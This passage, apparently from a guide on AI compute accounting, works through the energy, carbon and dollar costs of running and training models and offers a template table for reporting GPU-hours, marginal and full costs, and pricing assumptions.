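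Suppose a machine's GPUs draw 500 watts for two busy hours a day and 100 watts for the other 22, and the model processes 10 million tokens a day. The GPUs use 3.2 kilowatt-hours a day, including 1.0 during the busy hours. At the average carbon intensity of California's electricity, that is 63 grams of carbon dioxide per million tokens for the whole day, or 20 grams counting only the busy hours.

The working figure is slightly higher than the true marginal cost because the GPUs would have drawn 100 watts in the busy hours anyway. Subtracting that leaves 16 grams. The all-in figure is lower than the full cost because it leaves out the time when no model is loaded and the carbon from making the hardware.

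The dashboard is a useful example to follow because it also lists what its figures omit and roughly how much each omission would add. The lab measures only the GPUs. It estimates that other processors, memory and networking would add 15% to 30%, and that cooling and other building overhead would add 10% to 50%. Readers can then adjust the figures or decide that the omissions don't matter.

### A reporting template

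An AI experiment needs the same two figures in dollars, plus a few details because hardware prices change quickly. The template below covers the running example, assuming H100 chips, a cluster in use half the time, and team jobs that ran on machines that would otherwise have been idle.

| Figures | Final run | All runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours on H100s | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Marginal cost | $1,200 | $4,800 |
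| Full cost at the cluster's actual use | $28,500 | $114,000 |
| Full cost if the cluster were always in use | $14,900 | $59,600 |
| Price of renting the same hours | $23,500 | $94,000 |

| Details | Entry for the running example |
|---|---|
| How the team counted hours | Allocated hours from the scheduler's log, including crashed and stopped jobs |
| Utilisation | Jobs held 50% of available GPU-hours, averaged over a year |
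| Other work displaced | None |
| Electricity | 1.3 kW per GPU, PUE of 1.14, 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour |
| Equipment | $40,000 per GPU, 5.5-year life |
| Building and power supply | $18,000 per GPU, 15-year life |
| Discount rate | 9.5% |
| Rental price | $2.35 per GPU-hour, one-year contract |
| Price date | December 2026 for hardware and electricity, March 2026 for rental |
| Exclusions | Researchers' pay, data, administrators, maintenance and tax |
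| Starting models | None; the team trained from scratch |

A project that uses several kinds of chip needs a separate row of GPU-hours for each. If one paper reported 30,000 hours for experiment A and another reported 10,000 for experiment B, and neither named the chip, a reader would conclude that B cost a third as much. If the team had started from another group's model, the last row would give that model's name and, if known, its training hours.

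If a customer had been offering $2 an hour for the machines, the marginal cost of all the runs would have been $80,000 instead of $4,800. A team that can't put a value on the displaced work can write "other jobs were waiting" and give the electricity cost as a minimum.

In an abstract or a news release, one sentence is enough: "The project used 40,000 H100-hours, including 10,000 for the final run, at a marginal cost of $4,800 and a full cost of $114,000 on a cluster in use half the time." Readers can use the details to replace the team's prices with their own. For example, on a cluster in use 80% of the time, the capital charge of $1.36 per hour becomes $1.70 per hour used, electricity adds 12 cents, and the same project costs about $73,000.
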